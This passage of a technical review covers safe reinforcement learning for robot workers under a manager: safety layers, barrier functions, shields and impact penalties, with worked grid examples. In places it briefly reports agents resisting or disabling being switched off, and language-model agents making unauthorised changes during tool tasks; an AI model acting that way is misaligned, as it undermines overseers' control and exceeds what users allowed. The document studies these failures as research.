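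Another approach trains a separate policy to return the robot to safety. In *Recovery RL* (2020), a task policy proposes each action, and a recovery policy takes over if a critic's risk estimate for that action is too high. The task policy then trains on its own proposal paired with the result of the recovery policy's action, so it learns that risky proposals lead wherever the recovery policy takes the robot.

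In *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy*, Cao, Yan and colleagues (2024) adapted this to goal-conditioned workers that learn from a fixed set of recorded runs. Their method, RbSL, is one of those that Li and Zitnik tested. On a pick-and-place task with expert data, it reached 95% of goals at an average cost of 0.87. The next-best success rate was 92%, at a cost of about 3 or more.

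RbSL relabels a run only if it doesn't end in an unsafe area. This filter would accept the grid run that crossed three hazards, because that run ends safely at (3,1). The filter did little harm in the original tests, where no run could pass through the solid obstacles. When Li and Zitnik made the box passable, RbSL spent over a third of its steps inside it, and the filter may be part of the reason.

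### When standing still pays best

The main objection to penalising the worker is that it may learn not to move. A worker that stays where it is crosses no hazards, and if the penalty is large enough, nothing it could gain by moving is worth the risk.

This can happen even with a penalty that would be right for a trained worker. With a reward of 1 on arrival, discounted by 0.95 per step, a trained worker on the grid takes the detour once the penalty λ is above about 0.03 per hazard cell. But an untrained worker might reach (4,0) in 2 of 100 attempts and cross one hazard cell per attempt. Its expected reward per attempt is then at most 0.02 × 0.815, or about 0.016, so with λ at 0.03 it does better by standing still, and if it does that, it never finds the detour.

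A nearer subgoal changes this a lot. If the manager commands (0,1), one step away, and the worker makes one random move, the worker has a 1 in 4 chance of arriving and a 1 in 4 chance of entering (1,0). Moving is then worthwhile unless λ is above 0.95. This is probably the best argument for combining a constrained worker with a manager, and it would also explain why subgoals helped SPEIS.

The order of training matters too. Feng, Parimi and Williams added the penalty only after their navigation worker could reach its goals. Until then, the worker does harm without penalty, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a hospital ward.

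Safe-CRL largely avoids the problem because it multiplies survival by the likelihood of reaching the goal. A robot that stands still forever has Z = 1, but if it never reaches the goal, its value is 0. Even the action that leads to a crash after 10 steps has a higher value, 0.03. For the same reason, Safe-CRL will take a very dangerous route if it is the only one. Li and colleagues also tried giving log Z more weight than the theory prescribes. This generally raised survival, but its effect on reaching goals varied between tasks.

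RbSL uses separate policies for reaching goals and limiting cost, so the first is trained without trading one off against the other. The recovery policy, which limits cost, could still keep the robot from its goal, so Cao and colleagues also train it to reach the goal, using successful runs that incurred some cost. Even so, when Li and Zitnik adapted RbSL to a model of gene activity in heart cells, it reached the target in every run in two of the scenarios, but in no run once they added a state to avoid. It also never entered the forbidden state, possibly because it barely moved. They warn that their adaptation was crude. RbSL's results were also erratic in the U-shaped maze, where it reached 76% of its goals with six forbidden regions. With seven, it reached only 0.2% and still spent 24% of its steps inside the forbidden regions.

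These results show why a model's time in forbidden regions has to be judged alongside its success rate. To choose the final version of each model, Li and Zitnik considered only versions whose success rate was within five percentage points of the best, then took the one that spent the least time in forbidden regions.

Standing still isn't always possible either, since a robot running towards a ledge may be moving too fast to stop. A limit on discounted cost doesn't guarantee that the robot will avoid such situations, so *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) trains a separate safety policy using estimates of the worst outcomes instead of the average.

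If hazards fill the whole width of a corridor, the designer may want the worker to stop at the edge. RADT doesn't reliably do this. In one of the gene-activity tests, the forbidden state was the starting state, and RADT left it after three steps instead of five. That was sensible there, but a robot facing a blocked corridor might cross the hazard quickly in the same way instead of waiting. A worker that does wait needs a manager that can distinguish an unsafe subgoal from an unreachable one. HAC's manager can't, because it gets the same penalty for both.

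## Filtering the worker's actions during execution

A worker trained to avoid hazards still enters some of them. The arm that Li and Zitnik trained spent 5% of its steps inside a forbidden box, even when the box was a width it had trained on. The training itself is also dangerous. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) point out that an agent has to break a limit many times before a penalty teaches it to stop, which is unacceptable for a robot or a data centre's cooling system. They therefore enforce the limit with a separate module, called a safety layer, instead of training the policy to respect it. The policy proposes an action, and the safety layer either passes it to the motors unchanged or replaces it with a nearby permitted one.

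### The smallest change that meets the limit

The cost here is a physical quantity that has to stay below a limit C at every step, such as a temperature or the closeness of a wall. The safety layer predicts its next value with a formula that is linear in the action:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)ᵀa

The action a has one number per motor, and g(s) is the sensitivity, the amount that one unit of each motor's output adds to the cost. A small neural network computes g from the state. Given a proposed action a₀, the layer looks for the permitted action closest to it:

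minimise ½‖a − a₀‖² subject to c(s) + g(s)ᵀa ≤ C

If a₀ already meets the limit, it passes unchanged. Otherwise the closest permitted action lies exactly on the limit, and the shortest way there is straight back along g, the direction in which the cost changes fastest. The corrected action is therefore a₀ − λg for some number λ. Setting the predicted cost of that action equal to C gives

λ = max(0, (c + gᵀa₀ − C) / gᵀg)

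This λ is a Lagrange multiplier, like the one used to solve a CMDP, but the layer recalculates it at every step instead of adjusting it over many episodes.

If a single motor has a base cost of 0.5, a sensitivity of 0.5, a limit of 1 and a proposed action of 2, the predicted cost is 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, which is 0.5 over the limit. So λ = 0.5 / 0.25 = 2, and the corrected action is 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, with a predicted cost of 1. If a second motor has a sensitivity of 0.1 and the same proposed action, the layer changes the pair from (2, 2) to about (0.65, 1.73), correcting the first motor more because it affects the cost more.

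The formula assumes that at most one limit is active at a time. That is usually true near a wall, but in a corner, pushing the worker away from one wall may push it towards another. Dalal and colleagues had no trouble with corners in their tests, and a general-purpose solver can handle several limits at once, though it needs more computation.

They tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two of them a ball follows a moving target inside a bounded region, and in the other two a spaceship fires its thrusters to reach a target between walls. Touching a boundary ends the episode. Before the agent started learning, they trained the network for g on 1,000 episodes of random actions. With the layer in place, they counted no violations in any of ten training runs on any task. They also tried penalising the agent near the boundaries, using six widths for the penalised strip. Every width left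 many violations, and the best width varied between tasks without a pattern.

The layer also made learning faster. The spaceship learned to reach its target only when the layer was on, because otherwise it kept hitting walls and restarting. This is good evidence that a filter doesn't have to hinder learning, although all four tasks have simple physics and a safe region that is easy to describe.

### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

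A limit on the next step's cost allows a robot to approach a wall at full speed until the last moment. A control barrier function prevents this by restricting the approach as well. It is a function h(s) that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, such as the distance to the wall, and the filter permits only actions for which

h(s′) ≥ (1 − α) h(s)

where α is a fraction between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, a robot that is 2 m from the wall must still be at least 1.6 m away after one step, and 1.28 m after two. The margin can keep shrinking but never reaches zero, as long as some available action satisfies the rule at every step.

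*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) uses the continuous-time version, which limits how fast the margin shrinks. With a rate of 0.2 per second, a robot 2 m from the wall may approach it at no more than 0.4 m/s.

Motors usually control force, which changes the robot's speed straight away but its position only later. The usual remedy is to apply the rule twice. Let d be the distance to the wall in metres and v the speed towards it in metres per second, and set both rates to 1 per second. The first rule requires v ≤ d. The second treats d − v as a margin of its own and limits how fast that can shrink, which works out as

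acceleration towards the wall ≤ d − 2v

When the robot is 2 m from the wall and moving at 0.5 m/s, it may still accelerate at up to 1 m/s². If it is moving at 1.5 m/s at the same distance, it has to brake at 1 m/s² or more.

### A filter under a manager

The filter's check depends on the state and the proposed action but not on the subgoal, so a designer can use the same filter for every subgoal the manager sets. With penalties, the right size changes from one subgoal to the next.

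The manager may still command subgoals that the filter prevents the worker from reaching. Schmoeller da Roza and colleagues addressed this in their constrained hierarchy, a version of HIRO with a safety layer that Gorbov and colleagues call Safe HIRO. As Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, the worker trains on intrinsic reward as usual and the layer replaces its risky actions. The manager trains to increase task reward and also to reduce the number of times the layer intervenes. (They also mention HiSaRL, which protects the worker with a monitor built from Lyapunov functions.)

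The grid with three hazard cells between (0,0) and (4,0) shows why the manager's extra objective helps. Suppose the manager loses 1 point for each step and 1 for each correction, subgoals expire after 5 steps, and the filter holds the worker in place whenever it tries to enter a hazard. If the manager commands (4,0) and the worker knows only the straight route, the worker tries to enter (1,0) five times without moving, and the manager scores −10. If the manager instead commands (0,1), (4,1) and (4,0) in turn, the worker reaches (4,0) in six steps without a correction, and the manager scores −6.

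If the manager is penalized each time the filter corrects the worker, it can learn to avoid hazards from attempts that were blocked before they did harm. If it learned from task reward alone, it would have to send the worker through those hazards first. But if the designer sets the penalty too high, the manager may prefer subgoals that are easy to reach safely but don't help with the task.

If the system stores the filter's corrected actions, HIRO's off-policy correction will look for subgoals that explain choices the worker never made. The system should probably store the worker's proposed actions for this purpose.

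#### Vehicles with barrier functions

HMARL-CBF controls many vehicles whose paths cross in a road network. The higher-level policy gives each vehicle a skill with a set of end states and a time limit. A vehicle gets a new skill when its current one ends, while the other vehicles continue with theirs.

At the lower level, each vehicle chooses its action at every step by solving a small optimisation problem. The action must satisfy a barrier condition for each nearby vehicle or obstacle. Another condition steers the vehicle towards the end state of its skill, but the solver can relax that one by accepting a penalty. If reaching the end state conflicts with keeping a safe distance, the vehicle therefore keeps its distance. A neural network sets the other quantities in the problem, including how fast each safety margin may shrink, so learning can make a vehicle more or less cautious but can't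 remove the barrier conditions.

Ahmad and colleagues report success and safety rates of at least 95%, a large improvement in safety over existing methods. If the theory's assumptions always held, the safety rate would be 100%. The theory assumes that a model of how each vehicle moves is available and that every condition holds when it first applies. A car that is already too close when it comes into view breaks the second assumption. The solver also needs an action that satisfies every condition at once within the limits of the brakes and steering, and in heavy traffic there may not be one.

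#### A power grid with a shield

Filters that block or replace whole actions are often called shields. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) puts a shield under a policy that runs a simulated electricity grid. The policy can disconnect a line or do nothing. Before each action, the shield simulates the grid one step ahead. If any line would carry more than 98% of its capacity, the shield replaces the action with doing nothing. The lower level consists only of this check, so there is no learned worker and no subgoal in the usual sense.

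In one test, Malik forced a line out of service and measured how long the grid survived, up to 200 steps. The table gives averages over 20 episodes, and a peak loading above 1 means a line was overloaded.

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Actions blocked per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-hierarchical policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Non-hierarchical policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
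| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the survival time of the non-hierarchical policy but didn't prevent overloads. This is probably because losing a line can overload the others whatever the policy does next, and the shield's fallback action, doing nothing, doesn't relieve them.

With the hierarchical policy, the shield intervened about once every four episodes, so most of the improvement in the last row probably came from the policy. Testing the hierarchical policy without a shield would have shown whether it did, but the test didn't include that case.

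Malik did make that comparison on a much larger grid that the policies had never trained on. Peak loading was 0.98 for the hierarchical policy alone, 0.87 for the hierarchical policy with the shield, and 0.88 for the non-hierarchical policy without a shield. All the controllers survived the full 200 steps. Malik concludes that neither hierarchy nor a shield is enough without the other. The results on the large grid don't support that conclusion, and the line-outage test supports only the claim that a shield isn't enough by itself.

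### One step of foresight

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez criticise the safety layer in Safe HIRO for checking only one step ahead. Suppose a robot is moving at two cells per step towards a hazard three cells away, and can change its speed by only one cell per step at a time. A one-step check lets it keep its speed, because it would land one cell short of the hazard. On the next step it can slow to one cell per step at best, so it enters the hazard. To avoid this, it needed to brake on the first step, but the one-step check didn't require it to.

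Dalal and colleagues leave a margin before the real limit. In their ball tasks, the boundaries were at 0 and 1, but the safety layer began correcting at 0.1 and 0.9. They argue that in physical systems such as cooling plants and robot arms, adjusting over one or a few steps is usually enough to prevent a violation if there is some margin. This is reasonable for slow machines, but stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a robot that doubles its speed needs four times the margin. A fixed margin that suits one subgoal may therefore be too thin for another that gives the robot more distance to accelerate.

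Barrier functions can account for this if they include speed. The simple distance rule would have worked in the example with α = 0.5, because the robot would have had to stay at least 1.5 cells away after the first step, which it could only do by braking. But the same rule fails for a robot that is ten cells away and moves five cells per step, because it permits the first step and then no available action satisfies it. The designer therefore has to choose a barrier that accounts for how quickly the robot can brake.

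Another method is to work out the consequences of actions beforehand. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes shielding as a model-based technique in which formal methods construct the shield automatically. One such construction marks every state from which all actions lead into a hazard, treats the marked states as hazards too, and repeats until there are no new states to mark. In the example, it would mark "one cell away at a speed of two", and the shield would then block the move that leads there. If the model is right, this accounts for hazards any number of steps ahead, but the number of states can become unmanageable, and people often find it hard to understand why the shield blocks an action.

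A filter can also simulate several steps ahead, which Malik suggests for overloads that take time to spread. But learned simulators become less accurate the further ahead they predict. Gorbov and colleagues used one to train a worker, not to filter its actions, and its predictions became unreliable beyond ten steps. This is less of a problem with a manager that sets nearby subgoals. Theirs are about ten steps away, so a ten-step forecast covers the whole trip to the next subgoal.

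Limits on totals are harder to enforce than limits on each step, because a robot can stay within its power limit on every step and still run out of charge halfway. A filter could prevent this by using as its margin the charge that would remain after a return to the charger, but it would need a good estimate of how much the return trip uses.

### What the filter has to know

Gorbov and colleagues object that filters need information a learning system often lacks. Barrier functions require a model of the robot's dynamics, and shields rely on hand-written safety rules. Safe HIRO, they argue, requires a cost function that is known in advance and differentiable, so that the safety layer can follow its slope. In their ant maze, each step within a set distance of a wall costs 1 and every other step costs 0. The slope of that cost is zero everywhere except at the edge, where the cost jumps, so a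 safety layer can't use it to determine which way to correct an action. They left Safe HIRO out of their main comparison for this reason.

For many hazards, a good solution is to filter on the quantity behind the cost. Distance to a wall, for example, changes smoothly even if the cost doesn't. Dalal and colleagues also didn't need to know the cost function or the dynamics, since they learned the sensitivities from recorded steps. But the robot has to measure the distance, and some hazards give no gradual warning, such as a floor that looks dry but may be slippery.

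Learning the model also means the designer must trust another network. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez warn that the layer's guarantee depends heavily on the accuracy of its predictions, which may be hard to assess. Even a low prediction error is not enough to show that a layer is safe. When Dalal and colleagues collected training data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, the network's predictions became more accurate but the safety layer worked less well.

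Still, predicting one measured quantity one step ahead is much easier than learning a safe policy. A network with ten hidden neurons was enough in all four of their tasks. The designer can test the network once for all subgoals, although the tests should include the speeds and positions that the manager's commands will produce.

### When the filter blocks the only route the worker knows

On the grid, a filter that holds the worker at (0,0) leaves the state unchanged, so a deterministic policy outputs the same move again and the filter blocks it again. The worker crosses no hazards but never reaches its subgoal. In continuous space, a safety layer can cause the same deadlock by removing the part of each movement directed towards a wall, leaving the robot stuck at its safety margin.

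The usual remedy is to keep the filter on during training. With a reward of −1 per step, the worker loses as much by waiting at (0,0) as by walking, and the waiting never ends, so a worker that sometimes tries other moves can learn the detour. In Dalal and colleagues' spaceship experiment, the filter made fewer corrections during training as the spaceship learned to avoid the walls by itself. Training with the filter doesn't help if the hazard appears afterward, when the worker no longer explores.

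A manager can then break the deadlock. Subgoals in HIRO and skills in HMARL-CBF expire after a fixed number of steps, so the worker isn't stuck with one command forever. A manager that has learned to avoid corrections may choose (0,1) next, from which the worker can go round. But the manager may issue the same command again if it can't detect from the state that the way is blocked.

Dalal and colleagues also describe a backup that operators of industrial systems already use. A cautious controller takes over near a limit and runs until the system is well away from it. This reduces efficiency somewhat, and the system can return to the same place if the policy repeats its mistake. They present the safety layer as a way to make these takeovers rarer.

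Less restrictive filters may reduce the problem at its source. *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz, 2024) introduces a shield for robot navigation and compares it with classic shields and constrained training. In simulation, robots with the new shield reached more goals than robots with classic shields and had fewer collisions than robots trained under constraints. Classic shields therefore block some goals that a robot could reach, though "fewer collisions" implies that the new shield did not prevent all of them.

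## Penalising side effects that nobody listed

A safety layer needs a cost to filter on, and a cost critic needs one to learn from. A filter that keeps a robot away from walls will still let it walk into a vase if nobody has listed vases. Designers usually add a penalty for each new harm they discover, but *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* points out that this is tedious and does nothing about harms that nobody foresaw. The paper compares the difficulty to the frame problem in classical AI, which is how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged, because a designer who lists side effects has to state everything that the agent should leave unchanged.

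Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising change to the environment in general. They expected side effects to be harmful on average, because the existing arrangement of the world may reflect what people want. The designer then has to define a measure of change instead of listing harms.

### The baseline and the measure of deviation

An impact penalty subtracts a charge from the reward at each step:

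r(s, a) − β d(s′; b)

Here s′ is the state after the action, b is a baseline state, d measures how far s′ deviates from b, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A penalty is more flexible than a ban, since a robot penalised for breaking eggs will still make an omelette if the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, compares three baselines. The simplest is the starting state, which works if the agent is the only source of change. In one of their test grids, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who eats it. An agent penalised for any departure from the starting state may take the sushi off the belt to stop the customer eating it, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

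The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent may resort to offsetting, in which it takes the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt, because letting it break returns the world to the baseline.

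*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The penalty counts each change once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing the change later (offsetting). However, if the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the breakage is already part of the baseline by then, so the agent isn't penalised for it. The usual remedy is to simulate the future from both the actual state and the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing in either, and compare the results.

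### Relative reachability with one vase

A simple measure of deviation is 1 if the agent can no longer return to the baseline state and 0 if it can. This measure gives the same value for one broken vase as for a hundred, so once the agent has done something irreversible, further damage costs nothing extra. Krakovna and colleagues instead average the loss over all the states the agent might want to reach:

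d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every state x, and |S| is the number of states. R(s; x), the reachability of x from s, is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the best policy takes to get from s to x. If γ is 1 and nothing is random, R is 1 for a state the agent can reach and 0 for one it can't.

In the grid of ten cells, a vase stands at (2,0), between the start (0,0) and the subgoal (4,0). A state consists of the worker's cell and the condition of the vase. The worker can be in any of the ten cells when the vase is broken, but in only nine when it is intact, because entering (2,0) breaks it. From the start, the worker can reach all 19 of these states. After it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the nine with an intact vase, so the deviation is 9/19, or about 0.47. Walking around the vase gives a deviation of zero, because the worker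 can always walk back.

With a reward of −1 per step and the stepwise baseline, the straight route has a return of −4 − 0.47β and the detour has a return of −6. The worker takes the detour if β is above 4.2. With the starting state as the baseline, the penalty applies again on each of the two steps after the breakage, so a β above 1.4 is enough. The designer still has to choose β, but doesn't have to list vases in the penalty.

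The averaging matters in Leike and colleagues' box gridworld, where pushing the box into a corner earns only 2 points more than pushing it sideways, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026). Both pushes are irreversible, because even if the agent pushes the box back, the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The simple measure therefore penalises both equally, and it failed this test with all three baselines. Relative reachability passed with all three, because cornering the box makes more states unreachable. But it compares every pair of states, so it is practical only on very small grids.

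### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replace the list of states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, the agent learns a Q-function that estimates how much of that reward it could earn. The penalty for an action a is the total change in these estimates compared with doing nothing (∅):

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The method divides the penalty by the total Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the units don't matter, and multiplies it by a weight λ. Breaking a vase changes how well the agent could do on any reward that involves the vase, even if none of the rewards describes what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues found that as few as five random rewards were enough. The penalty also counts increases, because an agent that disables its off switch can earn more reward than if someone switched it off. In their tests, a weight above 1 stopped the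 agent from finishing its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and removed all the agent's auxiliary value, which made the penalty larger than the reward of 1.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

The future-task paper, also by Krakovna and colleagues, starts from the assumption that side effects matter because someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The agent therefore earns a bonus for its ability to carry out an unknown second task:

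bonus = β D Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

Each future task i is to reach one particular goal state, and F(i), the probability of task i, is the same for every task. Vᵢ(s) is the reachability of task i's goal state from s, with γ below 1. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then.

On the vase grid with γ = 0.95, a worker that reaches (4,0) by the detour has an average Vᵢ of 0.84 over the 19 states. If it breaks the vase on the way, the average is 0.46, because it can never reach nine of them. Suppose the task pays 1 on arrival. The straight route is then worth 0.815 × (1 + 0.46β) and the detour 0.735 × (1 + 0.84β), so the detour is better if β is above about 0.33. (The small bonuses before arrival, which this leaves out, also favour the detour.)

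Vᵢ is a goal-conditioned value function, which a worker that reaches subgoals already has, so in principle the bonus needs no new kind of network. For example, SORB's critic predicts −N, and the designer can calculate γᴺ from that.

But the worker's critic covers only goals that φ can express. If φ keeps only position, the vase grid has ten possible goals, and the distance from (4,0) to each is the same whether the vase is intact or broken. The bonus is therefore the same, and the worker breaks the vase. To avoid this, the designer has to train the critic on goals that include the vase's condition, even if the manager never commands them. Hindsight relabelling could supply such goals if the stored states record whether the vase is broken.

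#### A reference agent that does nothing

The bonus also encourages interference, because an agent can use the sushi in future tasks only if the customer doesn't eat it. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this with an imaginary reference agent that does nothing during the current task. Both agents then set out for the future goal, and the bonus depends on the slower one:

Vᵢ(s, b) = E[ γ^max(N(s), N(b)) ]

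where b is the reference agent's state. If the customer has eaten the sushi in b, the reference agent can never reach a goal that requires it, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it. The paper proves that this removes the incentive to interfere when the environment is deterministic. With random events, the reference agent would need to face the same chance events as the real one, which is hard to arrange outside a simulator.

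The reference agent does nothing from the start of the episode, not just for one step. This matters when, for example, a robot opens the front door to go shopping and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. The stepwise baseline penalises the robot for the vase when it opens the door and gives it no credit for closing it. A baseline that runs from the start gives the robot a reason to close the door.

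That baseline also restores the agent's incentive to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues propose removing this incentive by continuing to give the task reward for as long as the vase is safe. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for other side effects. They add that many tasks have no final state, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to resist being switched off.

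### Results on small grids

The future-task experiments measured interference on the sushi grid and side effects on four other grids. In the coin puzzles, the agent collects coins and can reach them faster by trapping boxes against walls.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
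| Future tasks, exact, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, exact, with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, learned values, with reference agent | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding an agent for being able to return to the start fails whenever the task itself is irreversible, such as collecting a coin that then disappears. The exact future-task method ran out of memory on the three-coin puzzle. The method in the last row is the most relevant to a worker because it uses a learned goal-conditioned network. It prevented about two-thirds of the side effects in the hardest puzzle. The network was tiny, and each experience updated its estimates for only ten goals, so a modern worker's critic might do better.

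Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation on five grids that covered side effects, offsetting, interference and resistance to being switched off. The full method, which planned with a perfect model, passed all five. It failed at least one when it used the starting-state or inaction baseline instead, or when it penalised only decreases. Relative reachability failed two, but Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five with the stepwise baseline and a penalty for increases. If so, it failed mainly because it lacked these two features, not because it counts reachable states instead of rewards.

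### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building or removing patterns and for reaching an exit. Fragile green patterns nearby are worth no points. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent, and the rules forbid any training penalty that singles out green cells.

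"SafeLife 1.0: Exploring Side Effects in Complex Environments" tested a penalty for each cell that differed from its starting state. When the agent had to build patterns on a static board, a penalty of 1 per cell reduced the side-effect score from 0.35 to 0.21 and performance from 0.48 to 0.42. The results were much worse on boards with "spawners", which create yellow cells at random. In one removal task, a penalty of 0.5 raised the disturbance to yellow cells from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agents destroyed the new cells to keep the board as it was. When the agent only had to reach the exit, a penalty of 0.1 reduced the completion rate from 64% to 7% and didn't reduce side effects.

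*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. A network trained on random exploration compressed each view of the board to one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The table compares this method with PPO, a standard algorithm, run without a penalty.

| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects as a share of PPO's |
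|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | higher | 28% |
| Remove patterns | similar | about 75% |
| Build patterns, many green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 111% | 39% |

A general penalty can therefore prevent much of the damage in a complicated world without much loss of reward. The size of the benefit is less certain, because in a second set of runs on the first task, the same settings left just over half of PPO's side effects rather than 28%. The agents in the table were also tested on the boards they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase when training covered more boards. An agent with a starting-state penalty caused fewer side effects in the second and third tasks, though it earned less reward. The agent that preserved attainable utility stopped moving when the penalty's weight was high enough.

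### When change is a poor guide to harm

Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing the weight of the penalty can't fix this, because the penalty measures mass rather than harm. Attainable utility preservation can distinguish the two reactions if the designer supplies auxiliary rewards that value clean air, but the designer then has to foresee what matters, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

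Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If a self-driving car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes, so the stepwise baseline includes a crash at every moment. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, the car would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee on its seats. Similarly, a walking robot may fall if its motors stop. For a worker like the ant, a better baseline would be a policy that stops safely and stands still, but someone has to design or train it.

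The penalty's weight is also hard to set. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent begins to work. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be so narrow that one reduction takes the agent from inaction to unsafe behaviour. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, concludes that low impact is hard even to define.

### Work since 2025

Some recent methods penalise only changes that seem harmful. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises an action only if it negatively affects values that the agent imagines for the situation. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a weighted harm rate, measured against a reference action or an existing policy. It still uses a baseline, but only for a specific outcome, so it doesn't cover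 harms that nobody listed. Other work learns specific penalties from examples.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents. During use, the penalty's weight rises after bad outcomes and falls after good ones.

The problem has persisted in much more capable systems. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 tasks involving software tools. In 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal, the model also made changes that the user hadn't authorised. The benchmark measures how common side effects are, but it has to specify which changes each task authorises, so it doesn't show how to avoid such a list.

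### An impact penalty on a worker under a manager

There appears to be no published experiment with an impact penalty on a worker under a manager. The closest work is an appendix to *Be Considerate* (2021), which represents other agents by the skills they may want to use, so that the acting agent can avoid making those skills useless. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) leaves extending attainable utility preservation to several agents as a problem for future theory. The analysis of a manager and worker below is therefore based on reasoning rather than experiments.

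The main difficulty is deciding when the baseline should start. Each subgoal gives the worker a new problem, so the natural choice is to reset the baseline to the state in which the manager issues the subgoal. The alternative is to keep one baseline for the whole episode.

#### Ten glasses and a baseline that resets

Suppose a room contains ten identical glasses, and the state records how many are intact, from 0 to 10. Each broken glass puts one of these 11 values out of reach, so it adds 1/11, or about 0.09, to the relative reachability measure. Amodei and colleagues suggested giving an agent a limited impact budget, which the designer here sets at 0.1 per subgoal.

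If the baseline resets at each subgoal, the worker can break one glass during every subgoal and stay within the budget each time. After ten subgoals, no glasses are left, and the deviation from the start of the episode is 0.91. With a fixed baseline, breaking the second glass would bring the deviation to 0.18, which is over the budget, so the worker has to leave it intact. The stepwise baseline resets even more often, so a limit on each step would have the same weakness.

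Keeping the baseline fixed doesn't make the worker more careful if the designer uses a simple penalty instead of a budget. Suppose the worker receives the penalty at the end of each subgoal and β is 20. Breaking a glass adds 1.8 to the penalty, so the worker does it whenever this saves two steps. With a fixed baseline, the penalty also covers glasses the worker broke earlier, but the worker can no longer change that amount, so its choice stays the same. The manager's choice might change if the penalties also reduce its reward, because a glass broken during the first of ten subgoals would then reduce that reward by 1.8 ten times.

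#### A gate and a baseline that doesn't reset

Suppose the manager tells the worker to open a gate for another robot and then go to a charger four steps away. The penalty also counts reversible changes, as attainable utility preservation does, and grows by 2 for each step the gate is open. Closing the gate takes the worker one step.

| Worker's choice during the second subgoal | Fixed baseline (gate closed) | Reset baseline (gate open) |
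|---|---|---|
| Leave the gate open | −4 − 8 = −12 | −4 |
| Close it, then go | −5 | −5 − 10 = −15 |

With the fixed baseline, the worker closes the gate and undoes what the first subgoal was meant to achieve, while with the reset baseline it leaves the gate open. Undiscounted relative reachability wouldn't penalise the open gate, because the worker can close it again. But it would penalise irreversible changes that the manager had commanded, such as breaking eggs, and under a fixed baseline these penalties could use up the budget for every later subgoal.

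#### A baseline that the manager updates

One way to handle both examples is to use the state at the start of the episode as the baseline and update it only with changes the manager has commanded. The baseline would still contain ten intact glasses, but the gate would be open. Lindner and colleagues propose a similar method for tasks with a goal state. A causal model identifies the consequences of reaching the goal, and the agent may undo any other changes. Every subgoal is a goal state, so the method fits a worker well.

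However, the worker can't tell from a command whether its result should last. The worker may be commanded to open a gate or the front door, but the gate should stay open for the other robot, while the front door should be closed after the robot leaves to go shopping. The manager would have to add that information to the command, and it would learn to do so correctly only if mistakes lowered its own reward.

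The manager may also need changes that its commands don't specify. In Ant Push, it gets the ant to push the block aside by commanding positions for the ant. If the baseline includes only the commanded changes, moving the block counts as a side effect. A worker with a high enough penalty would not push it, and the ant would never reach its target.

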